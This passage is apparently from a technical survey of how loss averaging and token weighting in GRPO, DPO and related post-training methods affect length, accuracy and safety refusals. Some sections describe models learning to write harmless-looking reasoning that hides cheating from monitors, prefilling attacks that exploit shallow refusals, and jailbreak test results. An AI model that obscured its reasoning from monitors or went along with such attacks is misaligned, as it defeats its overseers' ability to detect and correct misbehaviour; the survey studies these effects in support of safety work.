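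These percentages are shares of the loss weight and don't measure any loss of safety. An answer's effective weight also depends on its gradients. If every token's gradient were the same size and pointed in an unrelated direction, the size of an answer's summed gradient would grow with the square root of its token count. The refusal would then supply 18% of the update under per-token averaging and 82% under per-answer averaging. The experiments described below measured accuracy in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, so they don't show how either rule affects refusals.

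GRPO applies the same average to its KL penalty and the preference signal, so changing the averaging rule rescales both at each token without changing their ratio.

### Dividing by each answer's own length

Suppose two correct answers to a prompt have 100 and 400 tokens, and both have an advantage of +1. Per-answer averaging gives each token a weight of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.0025 in the long one, before dividing by G, so training favours short correct answers. For two wrong answers of the same lengths with an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.01 and −0.0025, so the long answer gets a weaker penalty per token. A model that keeps getting a problem wrong can therefore reduce the penalty on each token by writing longer answers.

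*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this partly explains why reasoning models write longer answers as training goes on, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, answers under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had stopped improving much. Under Dr. GRPO, answer length levelled off, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were substantially shorter. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by their standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length weighting.

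Two smaller results are consistent with this. *R²PO* (2026) found that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to a sample of 100 school mathematics problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers stayed at 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone, which suggests that the weak penalty on long wrong answers causes much of the increase in length.

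Many teams divided the loss by answer length without deliberately choosing to. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five open-source implementations of PPO, the older method that GRPO builds on, and found that all five did this, although PPO's published objective does not. The habit may come from pretraining, where every training text has the same length, so the division only rescales the loss.

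A preference for short answers can also change what a model reports. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trained a vision model to find objects in crowded images, where a shorter answer contains fewer objects. Early in training, shorter answers were more likely to have positive advantages, and per-answer averaging amplified this tendency, pushing the model to report fewer objects. The paper therefore switched to a fixed divisor.

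The average update can even make success less likely. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives an example with three outcomes: a 100-step failure with probability 0.1, a one-step success with probability 0.1 and a 100-step success with probability 0.8. Dividing by length gives the one-step success 100 times the weight of either other outcome. Raising its probability pushes down the other two, and the long success is pushed down most because it is the most common. The long success loses so much probability that the failure also becomes more likely.

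Per-answer averaging can still produce better results over a longer training run. In a simulated task that Schwab built to show the effect, the average reward started at 0.855. After 512 attempts, it had fallen by 0.004 with per-answer averaging and risen by 0.021 without it. After 8,192 attempts, it was 0.971 with per-answer averaging and 0.955 without it.

### Averaging over all tokens

*DAPO* gives two reasons for counting every token equally. A model should learn as much from each step of a good long solution as from each step of a short one, and long answers full of repetition or gibberish should get their full penalty.

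A drawback of averaging over tokens is that the balance between right and wrong answers depends on their lengths. If k of G answers are right, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of √((G−k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(G−k)). Summed over answers, the advantages on each side total √(k(G−k)) in size, so right and wrong answers balance exactly. Summing over tokens multiplies each side's total by the average length of its answers. If wrong answers are twice as long on average, they get two thirds of the weight.

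Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with eight 20-token refusals, which earn a reward, and eight 400-token answers that comply. Per-token averaging puts 95% of the weight on making the compliant answers less likely and 5% on making the refusals more likely. The probability removed from those eight compliant answers shifts to other responses, and some of it may go to other compliant answers.

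Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this dependence sign-length coupling. Their remedy averages over tokens separately within the right and the wrong answers and then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each. This amounts to dividing each answer's loss by the average length of its own side:

$$\frac{1}{G}\Big[\frac{1}{\bar T_+}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\sum_t L_{i,t}+\frac{1}{\bar T_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\sum_t L_{i,t}\Big]$$

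Here T̄₊ and T̄₋ are the average lengths of right and wrong answers. In the dangerous-request example, refusals and compliant answers now each get half the weight. The rule doesn't raise the refusal's weight in the first example, because the refusal and the helpful answer both have positive advantages. If they share an average, the refusal still gets 5%.

Whether the coupling counts as a bias depends on the standard. The fixed-length rule also has it, but its average update follows the gradient of expected reward exactly, apart from clipping and a constant factor. Judged against that gradient, per-answer averaging is the biased rule, though its updates are less noisy. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 answers to a mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B and found that the variance of an answer's summed gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. If that holds, the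 noise-to-signal ratio for a batch with one 20-token and one 400-token answer is more than twice as high under the per-token and fixed-length rules as under the per-answer rule.

In its lowest-noise form, VL Norm, the rule proposed by He and colleagues, keeps the relative weights of per-answer averaging but rescales them to add up to a fixed total. On a number puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO and VL Norm reached in 375 steps the accuracy that DAPO alone reached in 1,000. Their proof that the rule is unbiased assumes that answer lengths are fixed. In practice, the model's choices determine both the length and the reward, so the rule still favours short correct answers over long ones.

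### Comparisons of the rules

The measured differences in accuracy are mostly small. *DAPO* added its changes to a 32-billion-parameter model one after another, and the switch to per-token averaging raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 41% to 42%. *DAPO* kept the switch mainly because it made training steadier and the growth in answer length healthier.

Huang and colleagues compared three rules. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 answers per prompt, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, first at its peak and then at the last step.

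| Training set and model | Per answer | Per token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Peak scores differ by at most 1.3 points. The rules differ more clearly at the last step, where per-token averaging scored lowest in three of the four settings and the balanced rule scored highest in three. The results don't include margins of error, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

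The variation in answer length and the length gap between right and wrong answers seem to explain which of the older rules did better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied widely in length, with a modest gap between right and wrong ones, which suits the per-token average. Qwen3-1.7B's answers varied less and had a larger gap, which suits the per-answer average.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found a similar split but explained it differently. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on easy and hard mathematics problems, with eight answers per prompt, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The base version, which had only been pretrained, learned faster and reached higher accuracy with per-token averaging. The version that had already had alignment training did better with per-answer averaging on most datasets. Their explanation is that an aligned model already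 reasons in a stable way, which equal token weights can disturb. The models in the Balanced Aggregation experiments also fit this pattern, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model and Qwen3-1.7B is not. Nobody has separated the two explanations in these experiments, but a team can measure answer lengths in its own run.

The choice of averaging method may matter less in very long runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, found that loss aggregation mainly changes how efficiently a run uses computing power and has little effect on the performance the run eventually approaches. That finding concerns performance on the trained tasks, and a safeguard that receives 5% of the weight could weaken without affecting that performance.

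### Sequence-level methods

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) replaces GRPO's separate probability ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i=\Big(\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This makes training more stable for mixture-of-experts models. Their token ratios are noisy because they send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. The length bias remains because the gradient of log s_i is the average of the token gradients, so GSPO divides by answer length just as the per-answer rule does.

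*ReSPO* (2026) describes a second effect of the exponent. If every token becomes 0.2% more probable, s is 1.002 for both answers in the running example, but the refusal as a whole becomes 4% more probable and the 400-token answer becomes 2.2 times as probable. Because GSPO clips based on s, it allows the probability of a long answer to change much more than that of a short one.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that GSPO can make answers collapse in length. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave longer answers as it trained under GRPO and steadily shorter ones under GSPO. They argue that clipping whole answers, with a looser upper limit than lower limit, removes more wrong answers than right ones, so right answers dominate the update and dividing by length favours the short ones. Adding harder mathematics problems to the data prevented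 the collapse, so GSPO was not the only cause.

LUSPO multiplies each answer's loss by its length. Compared with GSPO, it raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four mathematics benchmarks from 37.3% to 41.3%, and the score of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on AIME 2025 from 59.2% to 76.3%. Answers also became about 50% to 60% longer, and the extra reasoning may account for much of the gain. The change reduces the 20-token refusal's share of the weight from 50% back to 5%.

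### Length bias in DPO

DPO sums the log-ratios of an answer's tokens without averaging them. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out, its gradient coefficient is the same for every token in an answer, so a longer answer has more influence on the gradient. Raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 nats adds 4 nats to the log-ratio of a 400-token answer and 0.2 nats to that of a 20-token answer. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, training can easily lower the loss through small changes to the probabilities of many tokens, and the model can learn to be wordy.

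In safety data, the rejected answer is often the longer one. Suppose β is 0.1, so that a 95% preference for a 20-token refusal over a 400-token compliant answer requires a lead of 29 nats. Making each token of the compliant answer 7% less probable is enough, even if the refusal becomes no more probable.

The usual remedy is to divide each log-ratio by the length of its answer:

$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

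Averaging the loss over each answer's tokens gives the refusal and the compliant answer equal total weight. β then needs a value larger than 0.1, because dividing 0.1 by the long answer's 400 tokens leaves almost no gradient on each token.

Dividing an answer's whole loss by its length would leave the ideal model unchanged, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows for a related loss. Dividing only the log-ratio by the length instead replaces β with β/|y|, which varies from answer to answer. If this is read as the strength of a KL constraint, the constraint is 20 times weaker on the 400-token answer than on the 20-token refusal. The length is also unknown until the answer ends, so the exact derivation of DPO no longer applies.

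### Choosing a rule and checking the logs

| Rule | What speaks for it | Sign of distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Per answer | Short refusals keep their weight; gradients are less noisy; it did better on already aligned models | Wrong answers lengthen while right ones do not |
| Per token | Long solutions and long failures count in full; it suits widely varying lengths | The loss stays away from zero |
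| Fixed length | It follows expected reward, and other answers don't change a token's weight | Gradients get larger and noisier as answers lengthen |
| Balanced | Right and wrong answers balance whatever their lengths | Short answers lose weight to long ones with the same sign |
| GSPO | It is stable for mixture-of-experts models | Answers shrink, and clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones |
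| DPO with summed log-ratios | It keeps the exact link to the KL constraint | The lead grows while the preferred answer's own log-ratio does not |

The most useful quantities to log are the average length of right answers and the average length of wrong ones. *Cliff* (2026) derives that GRPO pushes towards longer answers only when right answers are longer than wrong ones, which is consistent with rules that sum advantages over tokens. If the gap between the two averages grows in either direction, length is affecting the update.

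The same imbalance appears in the loss. On the first update after sampling, the loss equals minus the weighted average of the advantages. Per-answer averaging makes this average zero for each group. Under per-token averaging, eight right answers of 200 tokens each and eight wrong answers of 400 tokens each give a loss of +0.33. In the Balanced Aggregation experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the loss stayed well above zero under per-token averaging and close to zero under the other two rules.

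Total length is harder to interpret. *DAPO* recommends monitoring it alongside validation accuracy, and also tracking entropy, since very high entropy often accompanies gibberish and repetition. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) sensibly suspects the aggregation rule when length rises gradually and accuracy stays flat. But Verma blames per-token averaging for the bias that Dr. GRPO removes and recommends per-answer averaging instead, although Dr. GRPO was a response to per-answer averaging. If the extra length is in wrong answers, switching to per-answer averaging could make the problem worse.

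None of these logs covers safeguards directly. A run that includes safety data can also record the sum of token weight times absolute advantage over all refusals, divided by the same sum over the whole batch. This ratio takes almost no compute and shows when longer answers elsewhere in the data are reducing the weight on refusals.

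## Choosing which tokens in an answer count

An averaging rule gives every token in an answer the same weight. The simplest way to weight tokens differently is a mask, which multiplies each token's loss by 1 or 0. Most masks keep the loss only on the kinds of text the model will have to write when people use it.

| Text | Usual weight | Effect of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | The model also learns to write users' requests |
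| Tool output, such as search results | 0 | The model learns to predict the results and may start to invent them |
| Reasoning before the answer | 1 | The reasoning changes only as a side effect of training on the answer |
| Final answer | 1 | The answer changes only as a side effect of training on the reasoning |

Masked tokens stay in the model's context, so training on later tokens still changes how the model uses the masked ones. In GRPO, a mask that multiplies a token's whole loss also removes the KL penalty on that token. Masking can also change the weight of the tokens that remain. If the loss for each response is averaged over only its unmasked tokens, masking 900 reasoning tokens before a 100-token final answer makes each answer token's weight ten times as large.

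### Output penalties that change the reasoning

Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If the reasoning affects the reward, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Developers can hide the reasoning from the grader, but GRPO gives every token in an answer, including the reasoning tokens, the same advantage, so a reward based only on the output still changes the reasoning.

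Suppose a model sometimes cheats on coding tasks. It reasons openly about cheating in half of its samples and vaguely in the other half. The grader deducts one point when the output shows signs of cheating, which happens after 60% of the open reasoning and 20% of the vague reasoning. Vague reasoning then earns 0.4 points more on average, so training makes it more common.

Drori and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, trained models against a monitor that saw only the output, and found that the written reasoning also became less revealing. They identify two causes. First, training reinforces whatever reasoning comes before a harmless-looking output. Applying the penalty only to output tokens, while the task reward still reaches the reasoning, addresses this. Second, a model that learns to write harmless-looking outputs may come to write its reasoning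 the same way. Using separate models for reasoning and output addresses this second cause.

The reasoning can also reach the grader by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported that about 8% of written reasoning had been exposed to the reward function. A team can check for such errors by planting a unique string in some of the reasoning and searching the grader's inputs for it.

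### Scores from the other answer or from other models

Token-weighted versions of DPO weight each token's log-ratio, which also changes the effective β at that token. Preference data record only which whole answer is better, so these methods need another way to score tokens.

*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) uses a mask that keeps only the top 40% of tokens. In preferred answers, the mask favours tokens to which the reference model assigns a higher probability than the trained model does, and in rejected answers it favours the reverse. A model with 0.5 billion parameters won 14.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard when the reference model was the same size, and 22.5% when the reference model had 10 billion parameters. Standard DPO reached 13.4%. A baseline that learned from the same 10-billion-parameter model without selecting tokens reached 20.3%, so most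 of the gain probably came from the larger model. Dong tested only on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which don't measure refusals.

*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTPO, a method that assumes the content two answers share is the most relevant to the question. OTPO compares the model's internal representation of every token in one answer with that of every token in the other. Moving weight between two tokens carries a larger penalty the less similar they are, and OTPO finds a way to move weight between the answers that keeps the total penalty low. Tokens with close matches end up with more weight. OTPO then rescales the weights so that each answer's total equals the length of the shorter answer.

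This assumption fits two answers that state the same fact in different words, but it fits safety data poorly. A refusal and a compliant answer often share the words for the topic and differ in the words that refuse or comply, so OTPO would tend to give more weight to the topic words. Li and colleagues tested mainly instruction following and summarisation, and acknowledge that they did not fully address safety risks.

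Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, instead estimate a reward for each token. In the best version of their method, they train one copy of the model, π⁺, with ordinary DPO and another, π⁻, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The weight is

$$w_t=\exp\!\big(\pm\,\mathrm{clip}(\log p^+_t-\log p^-_t,\;-0.5,\;1.5)\big)$$

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that π⁺ and π⁻ give the token. The sign is plus for preferred answers and minus for rejected ones. Preferred tokens get weights from 0.61 to 4.48, and rejected tokens get weights from 0.22 to 1.65. The argument behind the formula is that DPO works best when every token has the same expected reward, so the weights should correct real data towards that ideal.

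Liu and colleagues tested safety by training Llama-2-7B on safety preference data and giving it prompts from two benchmarks of harmful requests. The classifier Llama Guard judged 74.4% of responses safe with standard DPO and 96.7% with TIS-DPO. A version that needed less compute scored tokens by comparing one model's probabilities when instructed to be harmless with its probabilities when instructed to be harmful. It reached only 75.9%, so the gain depended on a good scorer. The trained scorers learn from the same labels as the final model, so they can repeat errors in those labels. The helpfulness tests used ordinary requests, so they don't show whether the model began to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

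### GAW-PO step by step

A rejected answer usually contains correct parts, and making them less likely can also make the preferred answer less likely. Dutulescu and colleagues designed GAW-PO to reduce this damage. Let g_t be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability and g₊ that of the preferred answer. A step of size η that penalises the token with weight w_t changes the preferred answer's log-probability by about

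$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx-\eta\,w_t\;g_t\cdot g_+$$

If the dot product is positive, the penalty hurts the preferred answer, and GAW-PO gives the token a smaller weight. The procedure has five steps:

1. Attach an adapter, a set of about 160 million extra parameters, to the frozen model. It serves only to measure gradients, because using all the model's parameters would cost too much.
2. Add up the token gradients of each preferred answer, dividing each by 2(1 − p) so that tokens the model finds surprising don't dominate. Average the results over all pairs to get a direction for the whole dataset.
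3. Take the dot product of each rejected token's gradient with the direction of its own pair and with that of the dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score, s_t.
4. Divide each score by the largest absolute score in the same answer, and set w_t = σ(−s_t / max|s|).
5. Train the full model with DPO, keeping these weights fixed. Preferred tokens keep a weight of 1.

Scores of 4, 0 and −2 in one answer give weights of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. Every weight must be between 0.27 and 0.73, so even the token that conflicts most with the preferred answer loses at least 27% of its standard penalty. Calculating the weights for 209,000 pairs took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

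With β = 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0% on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, and DPO averaged 41.0%. But GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high, and at equal rates the two methods performed similarly at this β. Their scores differed clearly at smaller values of β. At β = 0.002, GAW-PO had its best average, 47.8%, while DPO lost almost all of its performance.

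None of the 11 benchmarks measures safety. The direction for the whole dataset could cause safety problems because it averages over all preferred answers. If most of those are helpful answers to ordinary requests, the tokens of a fluent reply to a dangerous request may align with that direction and receive a smaller penalty. When the two answers share content, GAW-PO tends to reduce the penalty on it in the rejected answer, while OTPO tends to increase it.

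### Allowing for wrong labels

Annotators make mistakes, and a wrong label trains the model in the wrong direction. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, derive a limit on how much such labels distort the gradient. The weight that minimises this limit is

$$w_t\;\propto\;\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|\big)$$

Here η is the probability that the label is wrong, δ_t is the preferred token's log-ratio at position t minus the rejected token's, and λ sets how strongly the rule acts. A token gets less weight if its label is doubtful and its gradient is large.

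Nobody knows η during training, and calculating a gradient for every token is expensive. PORT therefore ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a batch from 0 to 1 and uses the ranks of the preferred token, F_w, and the rejected token, F_l:

$$w_t=1.5\,\exp\!\big(-0.3\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})\big)$$

When the model assigns a much higher probability to a rejected token than to the preferred token at the same position, that counts as a sign of a wrong label. This is a rough substitute, with a correlation of 0.45 to the quantity it replaces, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Tokens at the same position may also have little to do with each other once the two answers diverge.

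PORT's weights can range only from 1.11 to 2.02, so every token gets more weight than in standard DPO. Part of PORT's effect may come from this general increase, which acts like a larger β. Comparing PORT with a version that gives every token a weight of 1.5 would show how much the choice of tokens adds.

Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in a harmlessness dataset and used a safety classifier to judge the trained model's responses. The classifier rated 55% of them safe with PORT, 42% with DPO and 53% with the best alternative. With 40% of labels flipped, PORT reached 53% and DPO 38%. These tests flipped at least 20% of labels, so they don't show how PORT affects training on clean safety data. There, PORT could make a model slower to learn a safeguard it lacks. If the model strongly tends to comply and a correct label prefers a refusal, PORT reduces the token's weight by up to 26%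 from its neutral value of 1.5, as if the label were wrong.

### Two methods designed for safety

*STAR-DSS* addresses supervised fine-tuning on data that customers upload, some of which may be harmful. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) introduced the method. A guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, checks each training answer repeatedly as it gets longer. Its probability of "safe" becomes the score V_t for the latest tokens, and each token's loss is

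$$L_t=V_t\,L_{\text{SFT},t}+(1-V_t)\,\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_t$$

Where V_t is near 1, the model learns to imitate the answer. Where it is near 0, the KL constraint takes over.

The hardest test fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct entirely on harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful requests that GPT-4o judged safe.

| Training | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9 | 3.3 |
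| Removing examples that the guard flags | 56.4 | 79.2 |
| STAR-DSS | 72.1 | 89.4 |

The original model scored 90.2% on AdvBench, so STAR-DSS preserved nearly all of the model's safety on that test. In a milder test, with one part harmful data and one part safe data to nine parts mathematics, STAR-DSS's lead over simple filtering shrank to about three points.

Checking partial answers helps when the guard misjudges whole ones. Adding a misleading ending to every harmful answer raised the guard's miss rate from 3% to 34%, and the AdvBench score under filtering fell to 14.8%. STAR-DSS scores the harmful part before the misleading ending appears. With a different guard that missed 18% of harmful answers, the score fell by 23 points under filtering and by 4 under STAR-DSS. But if the guard misses the harm throughout an answer, STAR-DSS still trains the model on that answer at nearly full weight.

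The paper also proves a limit on how much harmfulness the training can add. The limit includes the guard's worst miss rate and the square root of twice the KL divergence over a whole answer, so it guarantees nothing once that divergence reaches 0.5 nats. The capability tests covered general knowledge, science questions and mathematics, so they don't show whether the model refuses harmless requests more often.

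Alignment-Weighted DPO gives the reasoning and the final answer separate weights. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, first fine-tuned models to reason about safety before answering. In about 15% of the remaining failures, safe reasoning led to an unsafe answer or unsafe reasoning led to a safe one. They then had another model rate the harmfulness of each part. With d as the preferred version's harm score minus the rejected version's, the weight on the reasoning is

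$$w_{\text{reasoning}}=\frac{d_{\text{reasoning}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}}+d_{\text{answer}}}$$

and the answer gets the rest. Each part has its own DPO loss, and the weights multiply these losses from outside. If the preferred version is less harmful by 1 point in its reasoning and 4 points in its answer, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

The formula works badly when the differences have opposite signs. If the preferred version's reasoning is 3 points more harmful and its answer 4 points less harmful, the weights are −3 and 4. The negative weight correctly favours the safer reasoning, but it also reverses the DPO factor that normally makes a pair's influence fade. The influence instead grows towards its maximum and continues until training ends. The published method selects pairs by the harm score of the whole response, which does not rule out such cases.

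Hu and colleagues tested 20 kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) across 44 categories of harm. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Safety reasoning only | With DPO | With Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.6 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

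The large gains on Llama-2 and Mistral were mostly on attacks in other languages. On direct harmful requests, Llama-2 did slightly worse than with DPO. General ability, measured by the knowledge test MMLU, was two points lower than with DPO on Llama-3.2-3B and barely different on Llama-3.1-8B. The DPO scores for the other two models are identical to two decimals, which suggests a reporting error. A run with both weights fixed at 0.5 would show whether the harm ratings help or whether separating the losses is enough.

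This method deliberately trains the reasoning to look harmless to a judge. The attack tests can't show whether the reasoning still reveals bad intentions, so a team that relies on monitoring the reasoning needs a separate test for this.

### Comparing chosen weights with equal ones

These methods are all based on the claim that some tokens deserve more weight than others. Comparing them with standard DPO doesn't test that claim properly, because most of them also change the total weight. Three of the experiments include better comparisons.

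| Method and measure | Standard DPO | Equal weights | Chosen weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTPO, AlpacaEval 2 corrected for length | 48.1% | 52.6% | 53.4% | Not reported |
| GAW-PO, 11 benchmarks at β = 0.002 | Near-total loss | 45.7% | 47.8% | 44.5% |
| TIS-DPO, safe responses | 74.4% | 74.9% | 96.7% | 21% |

OTPO scores 5.2 points higher than DPO, but weighting all tokens within an answer equally, with the same total weight for both answers, provides 4.5 of those points. In GAW-PO, roughly halving the penalty on every rejected token prevents most of the collapse. Choosing which tokens count adds 2.1 points, and more than half of that comes from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4% and equal weights scored 62.4%. This advantage may be fragile, because a variant of GAW-PO that used two directions for the dataset instead of one scored only 63.0%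 on that benchmark.

TIS-DPO gives the strongest evidence that the choice of tokens matters, and that evidence concerns a safeguard. However, its result for random weights exaggerates how much the choice matters. Liu and colleagues describe drawing those weights between −0.5 and 1.5. If they drew the weights uniformly, a quarter were negative and trained tokens in the wrong direction.

Before training, a team can run the weighting rule on a few hundred safety pairs and check whether the words that express refusal or compliance get less weight, on average, than the other words. If they do, the rule is likely to weaken the signal that teaches the model to refuse.

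## Keeping refusals from resting on the first few tokens

A loss can weight every token of a refusal equally and still teach the model little beyond the opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its answer. Such a model refuses reliably when its answer opens in the usual way, but it may comply if the answer opens differently.

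### How deep refusals go

Qi and colleagues compared base models with their safety-trained versions on 330 harmful instructions, counting an answer as harmful if GPT-4 gave it the highest of five harm scores. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but starting its answers with a refusal phrase reduced that to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For the base Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%.

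Pretraining had therefore already taught both models to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training can make a model look safe by changing only the opening of its responses.

To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same instructions and measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained model's predictions and the base model's at each position. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so the two models predicted similar next tokens well into a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer when it started the answer itself, but it continued harmfully 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given the first 40. Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prefilling attacks.

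### Why supervised training neglects the later tokens

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that tokens the model already expects produce small gradients. After "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is fairly predictable, even for a base model. They prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is at most a constant times √(2ε).

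Their measurements support only a weaker version of this claim. The base models' probability for the next token of a refusal rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off around 0.5. A token's gradient on the logits has size 2(1 − p), which is 1 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1.9 for a token with probability 0.05. A factor of about two is too small to explain the KL profile, especially since a refusal can have hundreds of later tokens.

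Cancelling gradients can further explain why training mainly affects the first few tokens of a refusal. Suppose that half the refusals in the data continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the model already gives each word a probability of 0.5. Each example's gradient raises the probability of its own word, but on average these gradients cancel. The average gradient is nonzero only where the model's probabilities differ from the data, which in a refusal is mostly at the start.

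*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, that gradients weaken with position because later tokens depend on longer chains of earlier text. This is less convincing, because each token has its own term in the loss, and that term reaches the model's parameters directly whatever the token's position. The paper's evidence is a KL profile like the one above, which fits the other explanations equally well.

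Reweighting also can't make up for examples missing from the data. As Qi and colleagues point out, people don't naturally write answers that begin to comply and then refuse. The later tokens of an ordinary refusal always follow a refusing start, so giving them more weight doesn't teach the model what to do after a harmful start.

### Why reinforcement learning stops where harm is settled

In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so the explanation has to be different. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the average gradient at a position depends on how much the choice of token there changes the expected harm. The proof has four steps:

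1. Give every complete answer a harm score between 0 and 1. Let h_t be the average score of the answers that the model would go on to write after the first t tokens.
2. Averaged over the model's choices for token t, h_t equals h_{t−1}. The change Δ_t = h_t − h_{t−1} therefore averages zero, and an answer's final score is the starting average plus all its changes.
3. The gradient of the average harm is the average of an answer's score multiplied by the sum of its tokens' log-probability gradients. This is the standard formula for learning from sampled answers.
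4. Replace the score with the sum of the changes. Changes before position t are fixed when the model chooses token t, and the token's log-probability gradient averages zero over the choices, so these products average zero. Changes after position t average zero whichever token the model chose. Only the product with Δ_t remains.

The result is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

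Once the text so far determines whether the answer is harmful, h_t is the same for every possible next token. The covariance is then zero, so later positions add nothing to the average gradient. Young calls the last position that still contributes the harm horizon.

Suppose a model starts to comply with a dangerous request 10% of the time, and every answer that starts this way is harmful. The covariance for the logit of the complying token is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and every later position has zero. If the model instead turns back at the second token in one fifth of those answers, the first position has 0.072 and the second has 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016, so the model gets some signal to turn back more often. But if training then cuts complying starts to 0.1%, the model rarely reaches the point where it could turn back, and the signal at the second position falls a hundredfold, to 0.00016, even if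 the model still turns back only one time in five.

Young also shows that when the weight on harm is small, the KL divergence at each position is at most roughly proportional to the variance of Δ_t. This bound matches the measured profile if the opening usually determines the outcome.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about average updates. In any one batch, the late tokens of a refusal still receive updates, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. These updates cancel out over many batches, so they mostly add noise. If the loss is divided by answer length, they no longer cancel exactly, because later tokens affect the length.

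The harm horizon is also less sharp if the reward model penalises a vague harmful answer less than a detailed one, because later tokens then still change the expected score and receive a gradient. The same is true if the current model sometimes switches to refusing partway through a harmful answer, because the earlier tokens don't fully determine the outcome.

Young extends the conclusion to DPO, but the proof assumes that the model samples the answers itself. DPO trains on fixed pairs that include harmful answers, so it can produce a gradient well past the first few tokens of those answers.

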